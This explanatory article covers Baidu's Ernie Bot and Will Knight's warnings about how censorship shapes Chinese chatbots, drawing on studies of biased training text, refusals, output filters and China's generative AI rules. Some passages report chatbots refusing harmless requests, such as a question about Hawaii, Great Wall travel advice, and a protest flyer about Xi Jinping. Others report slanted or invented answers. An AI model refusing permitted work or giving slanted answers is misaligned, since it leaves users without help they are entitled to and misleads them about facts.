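# Will Knight on Ernie Bot, Chinese chatbots and China's generative AI rules

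## Will Knight and the launch of Ernie Bot

Ernie Bot (Wenxin Yiyan in Chinese) is a chatbot made by Baidu, which runs China's best-known search engine. Baidu unveiled it in March 2023, less than four months after the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, and opened it to the public at the end of August, after the authorities approved it. Both chatbots run on large language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word, which lets them write and converse, but Ernie Bot also had to stay within the Chinese state's limits on public speech. Will Knight, who covers artificial intelligence for the American magazine WIRED, was one of the journalists who asked how those limits would affect it. He was worried about more than the bot refusing to discuss Tiananmen Square.

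Knight covered China's AI boom as a senior editor at MIT Technology Review before he moved to WIRED, according to *Will Knight*, a short profile from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). Before that, he wrote and edited for New Scientist in Britain. In a 2023 interview with the Carnegie Council, a nonprofit concerned with ethics in international affairs, he recalled that he began during one of the field's "AI winters", when a standard textbook gave neural networks one small chapter. He said his beat concerned the power of particular companies, relations between countries and the rights of individuals, all of which are relevant to a censored chatbot from one of China's largest technology firms.

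### How a chatbot is built

Developers build a chatbot in two main stages. In the first, pre-training, they feed the model a vast quantity of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and have it predict each token from the ones before. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct tokens more probable. Developers don't enter facts or opinions directly. The model learns only from patterns in the text, so its output depends heavily on which text they chose.

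After pre-training, a model can continue a passage but does not reliably answer questions. In the second stage, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge sample answers and developers adjust the model towards the kind of answer those people preferred. When Knight explained this process to the Carnegie Council, he raised the concern that it could also train a model to be convincing about almost anything, whether a political position or a product.

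Baidu's *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026) presents a model after pre-training on 33.5 trillion tokens but before any later tuning. The company then trained the model further, for coding and office work among other things, and released the result separately. Developers can also put filters around a finished model to check what users type and what the model returns.

### Censorship before chatbots

Chinese internet censorship developed to control text that people write. The state blocks many foreign websites and expects domestic platforms to police what their users post. It also controls what the press reports before publication. In Mind Matters' *China's Chatbot Toes the Party Line*, the science writer Heather Zeiger describes how media outlets receive a list of what they can and cannot report whenever something big happens, such as a Party Congress or protests at a Foxconn factory. A developer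 who gathers training text from the Chinese web is therefore collecting material that censors have already filtered.

A program that writes its own sentences fits this system badly because there is no author to warn and no draft to read beforehand. Zeiger recalls an earlier Chinese chatbot experiment that ended with the bot calling the Communist Party "a corrupt and incompetent political regime". In February 2023 a Hangzhou firm launched ChatYuan, a ChatGPT-style service that lasted six days. Users then found a notice that the service had violated existing regulations, according to Global Voices' *Will Chinese advanced AI chatbots survive China's online censorship?* (2023). A later notice attributed the outage to system maintenance, which left people guessing at the exact offence.

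ChatGPT was not directly available in China. Platforms including Tencent's WeChat had shut down local developers who plugged it into their own services, according to a Bloomberg report in Time. This left a large market open, and Baidu was the first big Chinese firm to try to fill it.

### March 2023: the launch

Robin Li, Baidu's founder and chief executive, presented Ernie Bot in Beijing on 16 March 2023, the same week OpenAI released GPT-4, the successor to the model behind the original ChatGPT. Li talked over a recorded video of the bot's answers rather than questioning it live. An ordinary search engine could have answered some of the questions, such as which part of China the author of *The Three-Body Problem* comes from. "I can't say we are fully ready," Li told reporters. One investment manager complained to Bloomberg that Li had given no details of the model or its data, and no comparison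 with ChatGPT. Baidu's shares fell 6.4% in Hong Kong that day, cutting the company's value by about $3 billion.

The fall in Baidu's share price reflected disappointment with the launch event more than with the bot, which hardly anyone outside the company could use yet. The shares rose 14% the next day, more than recovering the loss, after analysts at Citigroup and Bank of America had tried the bot and formed a good first impression.

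Only 650 of Baidu's business partners had access codes at first, Zhang (2023) reported in *Baidu's ERNIE* for the newsletter ChinaTalk. Some Chinese testers still got access. One group, AI Era, gave the bot a puzzle about a cage of chickens and rabbits with 10 heads and 18 legs in total. The puzzle has no solution, because even ten chickens would have 20 legs, and Ernie Bot replied that the numbers seemed wrong. According to ChinaTalk, ChatGPT often insisted on solving such puzzles. One puzzle is limited evidence, but it suggested that Ernie Bot was more capable than the staged launch had made it look.

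Foreign journalists got access in the following weeks. Stars and Stripes (2023) found that the bot's compliance with censorship seemed absolute, but that a little probing revealed abilities on a par with its international competitors. The China Project's *How good is Ernie, China's answer to ChatGPT?* (2023) cited the Washington Post's finding that any sensitive prompt ended the conversation. The article also noted that English accounted for 60.4% of the content on the world's top 10 million websites and Chinese for 1.4%, so a developer working in Chinese had much less good text to train on.

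Zeiger describes what happened in July when two New York Times reporters, Chang Che and Olivia Wang, asked the bot politically awkward questions in Chinese. Asked what happened on 4 June 1989, the date of the Tiananmen killings, the bot restarted and proposed a different topic. This is a refusal, which covers declining to answer, changing the subject and ending the conversation. Asked about Taiwan, it replied that the People's Liberation Army was "ready for battle" against separatists and outside interference. This was a slanted answer, meaning one that omits facts or repeats an official position as if it were neutral. Asked whether the "zero-Covid" policy had succeeded, it described the policy but gave no verdict, which is harder to classify.

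### The public release

Baidu opened Ernie Bot to everyone on 31 August 2023. DW quoted Baidu's statement that the bot was "fully open to the general public starting August 31", and Caixin's *Baidu Opens AI-Powered ERNIE Bot to Public* (2023) reported the opening the same day. Some accounts, including Zhang's *How ERNIE, China's ChatGPT, Cracks Under Pressure* (2023), give 30 August, probably because of the time difference, since 31 August begins in Beijing at midday on the 30th in New York.

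The release followed official approval and came about two weeks after China's Interim Measures, its rules for public generative AI services, took effect. Li had a commercial reason to open the bot to the public. TechNode's *Baidu opens Ernie Bot to public after regulatory approval* (2023) reported that he expected feedback from hundreds of millions of Chinese internet users to improve the underlying model. More than a million people used the bot on the first day, and for a time it topped the download chart of China's iPhone app store.

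Reporters quickly tested Ernie Bot on forbidden subjects. The news agency AFP, whose test appeared in Hong Kong Free Press' *Talk about something else* (2023), got state-approved answers to some questions and refusals to others. Zhang's testing for ChinaTalk examined more systematically how the refusals worked. If a conversation drifted near a sensitive subject, the typing box disappeared and the user had to open a new conversation. The bot would not accept questions that plainly crossed a line, such as "Should Taiwan be independent". It also rejected "Why is Hawaii a part of the US?", which has nothing to do with China. A crude filter that reacts to the form of a question would behave like this, though Zhang could only observe the bot from outside.

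Other answers contained text copied from published sources. When Zhang asked about the right of ethnic minorities to political self-determination, Ernie Bot replied with a passage that did not address the question, copied from a Chinese government white paper on human rights progress in 2013. Its answer on opposition to Myanmar's military junta included a protester's words taken from Chinese news reports of 2021. Zhang suspected that the safety restrictions pushed the bot towards trusted sources whenever a prompt looked risky.

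Ernie Bot also made errors unrelated to politics. When asked about "kidney slicing" (a Chinese internet phrase for alleged organ harvesting by criminal gangs) in northern Myanmar, it misread a colloquial word for kidney as "waist" and invented a local custom of cutting people open at the waist. Zhang judged it noticeably less accurate than ChatGPT on general knowledge, even though it could draw on Baidu's search engine.

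### From Ernie 4.0 to open weights

On 17 October 2023, Li demonstrated a new version, Ernie 4.0, live to a full house in Beijing. He asked it about buying property, gave it maths problems and had it write a martial arts novel. "Ernie is not inferior in any respect to GPT-4," he said, according to Fortune's *Baidu claims its Ernie AI chatbot is now as good as ChatGPT* (2023). The live demonstration answered the complaint about March, but it could not show that Ernie matched GPT-4, because Baidu had picked the questions. In June the company had already claimed that an earlier version beat GPT-4 at several Chinese-language tasks, citing a test by a state newspaper. Ernie Bot had 45 million users by October, compared with an estimated 180 million for ChatGPT. Baidu said Ernie Bot had 300 million users by June 2024.

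Ernie lost its place at the front despite its popularity. In August 2026, Baidu's management promised that the model would return to the industry's top tier, which implies that it had dropped out. TechNode noted in *Baidu says ERNIE will return to AI's top tier* (2026) that the return was still only a target.

Baidu has also reversed its position on open-source AI, which Li used to call a "wealth trap". In November 2026 it published the parameters of ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base for anyone to download. ChinaTechNews' *In Strategic Reversal, Baidu Open-Sources 280-Billion Parameter ERNIE 5.5 AI Model* (2026) attributes the release largely to the popularity of open models from rivals such as the Chinese firm DeepSeek. The tuned version followed on 24 November under a permissive licence, according to TechNode's *Baidu opens ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview weights with million-token context* (2026). Such open-weight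 models can run on a developer's own machines, outside any filters on Baidu's website.

### What Knight argued

Knight gave the Carnegie Council interview in October 2023, shortly before Britain hosted an international summit on AI. He was unimpressed by most of the regulation then under discussion, saying that much of it "just feels like theater", a way for people to show that they were doing something. He acknowledged that the European Union was proposing somewhat stricter rules. He expected few binding rules from the United States, because experts were telling the government that AI would transform the economy and the armed forces. A government that believes this does not want to slow the technology down, so it settles for voluntary promises. Rich companies were also lobbying to prevent anything tougher. Knight added that he was no expert on how governments regulate industries.

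He found it "alarming" how hawkish Washington had become about China, and he feared that a race to adopt military technology could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. The companies' secrecy also bothered him. He said it "does not feel like science" for them to advertise what might be the most powerful technology in history, refuse to let outsiders examine it, and then propose permits that would suit themselves.

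The interview does not cover Chinese chatbots or China's AI rules, so the remark about theatre is not a judgment of those rules. Knight also raised a worry about language models in general that is more relevant to Ernie Bot. He thought that talking to a machine could shift people's views slightly, as talking to a person can, which would give companies and governments a subtle means of persuasion.

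Zeiger quotes Knight for a single argument about Chinese chatbots themselves, that censorship could affect them more subtly than by putting topics off limits. Knight pointed to a 2021 study in which a program trained on a censored Chinese encyclopedia placed "democracy" nearer to "chaos", while one trained on Chinese-language Wikipedia placed it nearer to "stability". A user who gets a refusal at least knows that something is missing, but a chatbot that had absorbed associations like these might answer every question fluently and still lean one way in its choice of words. The study came two years before Ernie Bot, however, and extending its results to modern chatbots was Knight's own inference. Zeiger gives no date for his article, but he cites the New York Times test of July 2023 and the draft of China's AI rules from that April, without mentioning the final version, so Knight's piece had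 probably appeared by the summer of 2023.

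## How censorship reaches a chatbot's answers

Knight's argument, as Mind Matters quotes it, was about censored training text. Developers can also add censorship later, by tuning the trained model to decline some questions and give the official position on others, or by adding a filter that blocks banned words. Filters mostly produce refusals, while censored training text would produce slanted answers.

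### Censored training text

*Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021), the study Knight cited, compared the Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China has blocked completely since May 2015, with Baidu Baike, which belongs to the company behind Ernie Bot. Developers use both encyclopedias as training text. Baike's editors must register under their real names, and every edit goes through review before publication. Pages on national leaders or the military may cite only government outlets such as Xinhua. Baike has no page on the "June 4th Incident", and when Yang and Roberts tried to create one on the "June Fourth Movement", they got an error message. By 2019 Baike was 16 times larger than Chinese-language Wikipedia, which had lost readers and contributors because of the blocks. Baike's size makes it attractive to developers who need a lot of Chinese text.

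Yang and Roberts examined word embeddings from each encyclopedia. A word embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, 300 in this case. Words used in similar contexts have similar lists, so "purse" is near "handbag" and far from "airplane". Other researchers had made both sets of embeddings with the same algorithm, so any systematic difference had to come from the text.

The researchers measured how close two words were by treating each word's list of numbers as an arrow and taking the cosine of the angle between the arrows. This cosine similarity is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In an invented example with only two numbers per word, suppose "stability" is (1, 0) and "chaos" is (0, 1). If one encyclopedia puts "democracy" at (4, 3), an arrow of length 5, its similarity to "stability" is 4/5 = 0.8 and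 its similarity to "chaos" is 3/5 = 0.6. Subtracting the second from the first gives a mildly favourable score of 0.2. If the other encyclopedia puts "democracy" at (3, 4), the similarities swap and the score is −0.2.

For the main test, Yang and Roberts gathered related terms for each of ten categories, such as democracy or surveillance. They calculated the terms' average similarity to a set of positive words and subtracted their average similarity to a set of negative words. They did this once with words typical of party propaganda (stability and prosperity versus chaos and decline) and once with a general dictionary of positive and negative Chinese words. They then divided the difference between the encyclopedias by the standard deviation of the scores to get an effect size. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In the table, a negative number means Baike was less favourable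 than Wikipedia.

| Category | Propaganda words | General dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 |
| Collective action | −0.66 | −0.09 |
| Social control | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| People the party denounces | −0.91 | 0.50 |

Most of these results are what one would expect from a censored source. The gap for the Communist Party was large on both lists. Democracy scored lower in Baike on both, though the difference was barely statistically significant. Freedom differed only on the propaganda list. For dissidents and other people the party denounces, the two lists gave opposite results. Yang and Roberts suspected that Baike had too little about these people for the algorithm to learn from.

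The effect sizes are differences between the two encyclopedias, so they show that "democracy" leaned further towards chaos and decline in Baike than in Wikipedia. Knight's wording is easy to misread as meaning that the word was nearer to "chaos" than to "stability" within Baike, which the effect sizes don't show.

To test whether such differences matter in practice, Yang and Roberts built programs that label news headlines as positive or negative. They trained the programs on 4,984 headlines from a standard Chinese collection and tested them on 12,628 Google News headlines containing the study's political terms, leaving neutral headlines out of the main comparison. The two versions compared under each method differed only in their embeddings. With the most accurate of the three methods, the Baike version was right 82.8% of the time and the Wikipedia version 81.6%, so a developer who checked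 only accuracy would have noticed nothing wrong.

The mistakes, however, went in different directions. The Baike versions tended to rate headlines about freedom, democracy, elections and collective action more negatively than the Wikipedia versions did, and headlines about people the party admires more positively. One headline reported that Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, hoped Hong Kong could have the same democracy as Taiwan. A Baike version marked it as negative, but its Wikipedia counterpart and the human coders marked it as positive. This tendency sometimes helped, as when the same Baike version correctly marked as negative a headline about whether freedom was to blame for cancel culture. Mind Matters says that the Baike program also gave positive scores to headlines about surveillance, social control and the Communist Party, but Yang and Roberts found no reliable difference between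 the encyclopedias on those subjects.

These results are hard to apply to Ernie Bot for two reasons. First, the encyclopedias differ in more than censorship, including their size and who writes them. Yang and Roberts acknowledged that they could not isolate the effect of censorship, partly because it also influences who becomes an editor and what those editors know. Second, these embeddings give each word one fixed position, whereas a large language model represents each word according to the passage around it, and developers adjust the model further after pre-training. Even among the headline programs, the gap on freedom shrank from 0.13 with the least accurate method to 0.04 with the most accurate. Yang and Roberts expected larger models, including Baidu's early ERNIE models, to show similar differences but did not test any.

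### From word associations to whole answers

Five years later, Yang, Roberts and five colleagues tested large language models in *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026). They began with CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training. More than 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. That was about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who left out official websites would still keep most of this material.

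The team then took Llama 2, an open-weight Meta model with little Chinese in its training data, and trained copies of it further on different kinds of Chinese text. After training on 6,400 state-scripted articles, the model's answers were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same topics and ordinary Chinese web text had weaker effects. When asked "Is China an autocracy?", a copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democratic country, while a copy trained on the same number of ordinary web documents still called it autocratic.

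This is the best evidence that training text alone can slant a chatbot's answers, because the researchers chose the text themselves and changed nothing else. Knight, though, was worried about text from which censors had removed things, and this experiment added text that the state had written, so it does not quite test his point. Chinese web text has both problems, and nobody has measured how much each contributes. Waight and colleagues also acknowledge that they do not know how closely their extra training resembles the way companies build commercial models.

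The researchers asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 without knowing which answer was to the Chinese question. They judged that answer more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3% of the time, compared with about half the time for questions unrelated to China. When a language model did the judging, the figure was 84% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus. The pattern persists in newer models. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* describes an audit of GPT-5.5 covering 38 countries. Answers in a country's own language favoured those in power more where the media were less open. American companies do not tune their models to satisfy Chinese regulators, so training text is the most plausible explanation.

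People who write in Chinese may still see China more favourably for reasons other than censorship. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, tried to control for this by comparing answers within Chinese. They asked seven US models about the same subjects in Simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China, and in Traditional characters, which are used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Asked about the Uyghurs in Simplified characters, ChatGPT mentioned "some tense relations" with Han people, but in Traditional characters it described surveillance, camps and genocide.

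The overall results were less clear than that example. Ahmed and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise censored text, and for four of the seven models it flagged the Simplified answers more often. One of the four, Llama 3.2, showed a gap even when the questions were about random nouns, which censors have no reason to suppress. For the two Claude models, the classifier flagged the Traditional answers more often. Together, the models also refused more questions in Traditional than in Simplified characters, which one would not expect if mainland censorship caused the refusals. Because the classifier learned from Baike and Wikipedia, it may partly detect other differences between them, although it correctly sorted 91% of a separate set of news articles.

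### Tuning

Outsiders rarely see which answers a company rewarded when it tuned a model. According to ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*, the US-based research group China Media Project got the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen3 model to list the points it would follow when discussing China's international reputation. One was "Avoid any negative or critical statements". This is weak evidence by itself, since models can invent explanations of their own behaviour.

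Comparing models gives better evidence, though it is indirect. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked four Chinese and five US models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question 100 times. The Chinese models refused somewhat more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and US models. Censored training text alone should have produced a much larger difference between languages, so it cannot fully explain the Chinese models' refusals. Weaker technology cannot fully explain them either, because the gap between Chinese and US models narrowed on 30 less sensitive questions.

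Both results suggest that companies restrict their models deliberately, but neither can show whether the restriction comes from tuning or from a filter. Pan and Xu also note that ChatGLM, the only Chinese model tested in a version that predates the Interim Measures, refused least often of the four. Its academic origins could explain this just as well as its date.

### Filters on questions and answers

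Tuning makes an unwanted answer less likely but cannot rule it out. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* argues that tuning is too unreliable for a company that must meet China's strict legal standards. Companies therefore add filters outside the model.

A flowchart from the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, which someone posted on the social network Weibo, shows one such system. As Mind Matters describes it, a filter first checks the user's question for sensitive words and disconnects the chat if it finds any. Otherwise the model writes a response, which the same filter checks before the user sees it, again ending the chat if it finds sensitive words. The company also monitors the responses that get through for "risky words", and human censors review them. Qihoo 360 said it updated its list of sensitive words every ten minutes and shared it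 with the government's internet monitor.

The restarts and closed conversations that journalists encountered in 2023 suggest that Ernie Bot had something similar. ChinaFile reports that questions about human rights violations in Xinjiang got the same kinds of refusal as questions about Tiananmen. Ahmed and colleagues cite a March 2023 Reuters test in which Ernie wrote poems but replied that it had too little information on Xi Jinping. When Zhang asked for help with a letter to the US president about an interest in politics, the bot replied that it had not yet learned how to answer.

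Ernie was cautious only about particular subjects. It told Zhang that Richard Nixon was the best American president, and it made moral judgments and policy proposals of a kind that ChatGPT usually avoided. A filter like Qihoo 360's can explain the closed conversations, but it can only block answers, so it does not explain Ernie's military rhetoric about Taiwan or the white paper passage on ethnic minorities. Those must have come from the training text, from tuning or from material that Baidu's system looked up, but the journalists had no way to tell which.

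DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, made it easier to distinguish the model's own behavior from the filtering of its output. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers. ChinaFile reports that users of the official app saw it start to reason about a sensitive question, then saw all the text disappear and a refusal replace it. The model had evidently been able to write about the subject, which suggests that a check on the output removed the text. According to ChinaFile, DeepSeek's censorship is mainly in its app and website, but some of it seems to come from training and is hard to remove.

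### Measuring refusals

Refusals are the easier kind of censorship to count. When Pan and Xu asked their questions in Chinese, the Chinese company BaiChuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No US model refused more than 2.8%. Some of the refused requests were harmless. DeepSeek would not give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because of nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong.

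Researchers at the University of Southern California found a far lower refusal rate for DeepSeek. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) asked R1, in Chinese, to comment on 646 topics from an archive of articles that the Chinese authorities had suppressed. Only 12 requests, or 1.9%, produced an error message or a blank reply. But they counted only these as hard refusals, while Pan and Xu also included replies in which a model said it could not answer. The two studies also asked different questions, so the 1.9% figure does not prove that DeepSeek seldom refuses.

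Two tests from 2026 used newer models. *InfoOps Bench (2026)* compared how often 19 models complied with requests involving benign political claims and requests involving claims critical of China. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of the benign requests and 18% of the China-critical ones. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, complied 64 percentage points less often with the China-critical requests. Moonshot's filter blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical requests to Kimi, and the benchmark recorded these separately from the model's refusals. Ten of the 19 models had drops of less than 10 points, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 complied more often with the China-critical requests than with the benign ones.

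The other test, described in Osmonbekov (2026), *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, found a different problem in US models. Meta's independent Oversight Board asked ten models, nearly all of them American, for material criticising governments. On average they refused 34% of requests about five countries with restrictive speech laws, including China, and 14% of requests about five freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and fulfilled all five for one about Donald Trump. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick gave as its reason for one refusal that criticism of leaders could be "sensitive or illegal" in China, although the testers were in Australia. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests, so a developer can avoid this behaviour.

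### Measuring slanted answers

The University of Southern California team also looked for censorship in the answers R1 did give. In 72 cases, about 11%, R1's reasoning contained words from the topic but its final answer contained none of them. Twenty topics unrelated to China produced no such cases. Siyi Zhou, one of the researchers, told ChinaFile that this "soft censorship" was more common than outright blocking, and that the response "might be pure propaganda".

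Qiu and colleagues describe the 11% as off-topic answers, however, which are closer to refusals, so the figure does not measure slant. Counting keywords is also a crude method, because an answer could paraphrase the topic and score zero, or repeat every keyword and still give only the official version.

Their second method came closer to measuring slant. They gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and treated V3's output as the answer R1 should have given. R1's real answers often lacked words such as "transparency" and "objective" that appeared in V3's version. On general subjects, R1's answers used "innovation" and "enhance" more often, which are common in *People's Daily*, the party newspaper. But these are ordinary words, and V3 may have its own slant, so this evidence is only suggestive.

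Pan and Xu instead checked answers against known facts and counted those that missed the key points completely. DeepSeek's rate was about 22%, compared with 6% to 10% for the US models. But BaiChuan and ChatGLM, also Chinese, were within the US range at about 8%. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. This error might well have occurred because censorship left almost nothing about Liu in the model's training text, but language models also invent facts about subjects that no one censors.

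Other answers were more clearly slanted. When Pan and Xu asked about internet censorship, a Chinese model answered that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law", without mentioning the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites. ChinaFile reports that DeepSeek, when asked whether Taiwan is part of China, answered yes and wrongly added that the United States had acknowledged Beijing's sovereignty over the island. A user who did not already know the facts would have had no reason to doubt either answer.

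Slant is harder to measure where there is no agreed fact to check. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (2026), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues compared how favourably 19 models described 3,991 politically relevant people. The results differed between Chinese, Russian, Arabic and Western models, and with the language of the questions. Chinese models for the domestic market differed from those with an international focus, and US models disagreed with one another over progressive values. Such a comparison can show that models lean in different directions, but there is no neutral model to measure them against. Yang and Roberts raised this problem in 2021, when they asked what an unbiased attitude to democracy or surveillance would look like and how anyone would test for it.

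## What China's rules require of a chatbot

Chinese companies censor their chatbots partly because the law requires it. Their main legal duties are in the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator, issued with six other government bodies. The measures took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to providers, meaning organisations or people that offer a generative AI service, including through a programming interface that lets other software use the model.

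### From draft to final version

The Cyberspace Administration published a draft of the rules for comment on 11 April 2023, less than a month after Baidu presented Ernie Bot. DigiChina's translation, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), shows how much the government later relaxed them.

| Subject | April 2023 draft | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of answers | Content must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to increase accuracy |
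| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Providers must take effective measures to increase these qualities |
| Security assessment | Required before any public launch | Required for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Banned output | Retraining or a similar fix within three months | Prompt correction, with no fixed deadline |
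| Users' real identities | Required | No such clause |
| Overreliance and addiction | Providers must protect all users | Providers must protect minors |
| Fines where other laws set no penalty | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None |

The draft's accuracy rule was probably impossible to obey, because no developer can guarantee that every answer from a language model will be true. The final version instead requires developers to make an effort, which they can document. Dropping the real-name clause may have changed less, because it only repeated a duty from the Cybersecurity Law, which still applied.

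The government also made some duties stricter. Under the draft, a provider had to suspend or cut off anyone who used its chatbot to break the law. The final version allows milder responses, such as a warning, but requires the provider to keep records and report the matter to the authorities. The provider must also report illegal content it discovers, which the draft did not require.

### The main articles

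Article 2 limits the Interim Measures to services offered to the public in mainland China. A company or university that develops a model without offering it to the public there is exempt, so these rules do not stop a laboratory from studying an uncensored model internally.

Article 4 requires generative AI services to uphold the Core Socialist Values, the Communist Party's official list of virtues, which includes patriotism and harmony but also democracy and freedom. It bans content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security, harms the nation's image, or promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence or obscenity, as well as "fake and harmful information". Some of these terms are so broad that a company cannot know in advance what they prohibit, which gives it a reason to block more than the law requires. The article also requires companies to take steps to make answers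 more accurate, but gives no guidance for cases where an accurate answer, for example about 4 June 1989, would harm the nation's image in the authorities' view.

Article 7 requires providers to use training data from lawful sources and to respect intellectual property and personal information. They must also try to make the data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. Technical standards contain the detailed instructions for filtering out political content, which Article 7 does not mention.

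Article 9 holds the provider responsible, as the producer, for what its chatbot writes. If the provider finds illegal content, Article 14 requires it to stop generating and transmitting that content, remove it and correct the model, for example through further training.

Article 17 requires any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities. Article 20, which had no equivalent in the draft, covers foreign services. If one breaks Chinese rules, the Cyberspace Administration tells other state bodies to take "technical measures" against it, which could include blocking it.

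Penalties under Article 21 come mainly from existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where those laws don't cover a violation, regulators can warn the provider, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the problem. If the provider refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend the service. Criminal prosecution is also possible.

### Preparing a model for registration

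In practice, the registration procedure is stricter than the wording of Article 17 suggests. Bit Wise described it for ChinaTalk in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, after interviewing Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. The first of two registrations is largely a formality. It dates from 2022 and was designed for recommendation algorithms, whose operators could file up to ten working days after launch. Public chatbots then usually go through a second registration for large models, which takes place before launch and includes tests by the authorities. For the second registration, the company submits a report on its own security assessment, along with its user agreement, rules for annotators, list of blocked keywords and test questions.

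Much of the detail comes from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. It published its technical document TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), in February 2024. In May, the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China released a draft national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024). The two agencies issued the final version, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), in April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November. Baidu helped draft both TC260-003 and the final standard. DeepSeek, Alibaba's cloud company and Qihoo 360 were among the other firms that worked on the final standard.

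All three documents list 31 risks. Eight concern violations of the Core Socialist Values, including separatism and harm to the national image, and nine concern discrimination. The other 14 cover commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and wrong or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. TC260-003 also required providers to pay attention to AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or help make biological weapons. The national standard omits that passage.

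Under the final standard, a developer starts with the training data. It checks a sample from each source, such as a website, and must reject any source with more than 5% "illegal and unhealthy" content, a category that covers 29 of the 31 risks. It checks again after collecting the data, then filters everything with keywords, classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) or human spot checks. Finally, at least 96% of a hand-checked sample of 4,000 items must be acceptable, as must at least 98% of a machine-checked sample containing a tenth of the data.

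Chinese industry analysts call this approach "safe in, safe out", Bit Wise reports in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*. The approach makes Knight's worry about censored training text more pressing, because developers must remove more from text that censors have already filtered. TC260-003 went further and banned training on any information that China blocks under its cybersecurity rules, which, read literally, excluded Chinese-language Wikipedia. The final standard omits this ban but requires a "reasonable" combination of foreign and domestic sources. It is uncertain how strictly companies filter. An anonymous Beijing tech worker cited by Bit Wise argued that they could use forbidden data and hide it from regulators.

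The company must also train and examine its annotators, the people who label data and judge sample answers for tuning. Annotators can't review their own work. The company needs separate rules for annotation that teaches the model a skill and annotation that makes its answers "safe", and a reviewer must approve every item of safety annotation.

The developer also compiles a keyword list of at least 10,000 entries and updates it weekly. Each of the eight political risks needs at least 200 keywords, and each of the nine discrimination risks at least 100. Those minimums add up to 2,500, so the developer decides how to distribute the other 7,500. It also needs three banks of test questions, which it updates monthly.

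| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions on all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable answers |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refusals |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refusals |

These figures are the same in TC260-003, the 2024 draft and the final standard, but the final standard added a requirement that the banks cover every language the service supports.

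The 90% mark applies to the model's output before any other processing, so a company cannot pass just by putting a filter around an uncensored model. It has to change what the model writes, through the training data or tuning. This may help explain why some of DeepSeek's censorship remains when people run the model outside the company's app.

Once the service is running, the provider must check what users type and suspend those who repeatedly enter forbidden material. TC260-003 set the limit at three times in a row or five times in a day. The final standard lets the provider choose the limit but requires it to tell users the rule.

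### What is binding

The Interim Measures are binding, but the national standard is only recommended. The standard's main body uses "shall" for the 5% limit for data sources and the 90% mark for answers, but the sizes of the question banks and the 95% refusal rate are in an appendix marked "for Reference".

A company that ignored the appendix would still be taking a risk, since it has to convince officials that its chatbot is safe. According to Bit Wise, NetEase, a Chinese technology firm, advises that provincial offices of the Cyberspace Administration often expect more than the standard requires. NetEase recommended at least 5,000 to 10,000 general questions instead of 2,000, and a refusal rate of at least 97%. NetEase sells compliance services, so it benefits if the process sounds demanding, but its advice fits the lawyers' accounts of repeated testing.

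### What a refusal test misses

Suppose a developer writes the minimum 500 questions that its model should refuse, and asks the model all of them. At a threshold of 95%, the model must refuse at least 475 and may answer at most 25. At 97%, it must refuse at least 485 and may answer at most 15.

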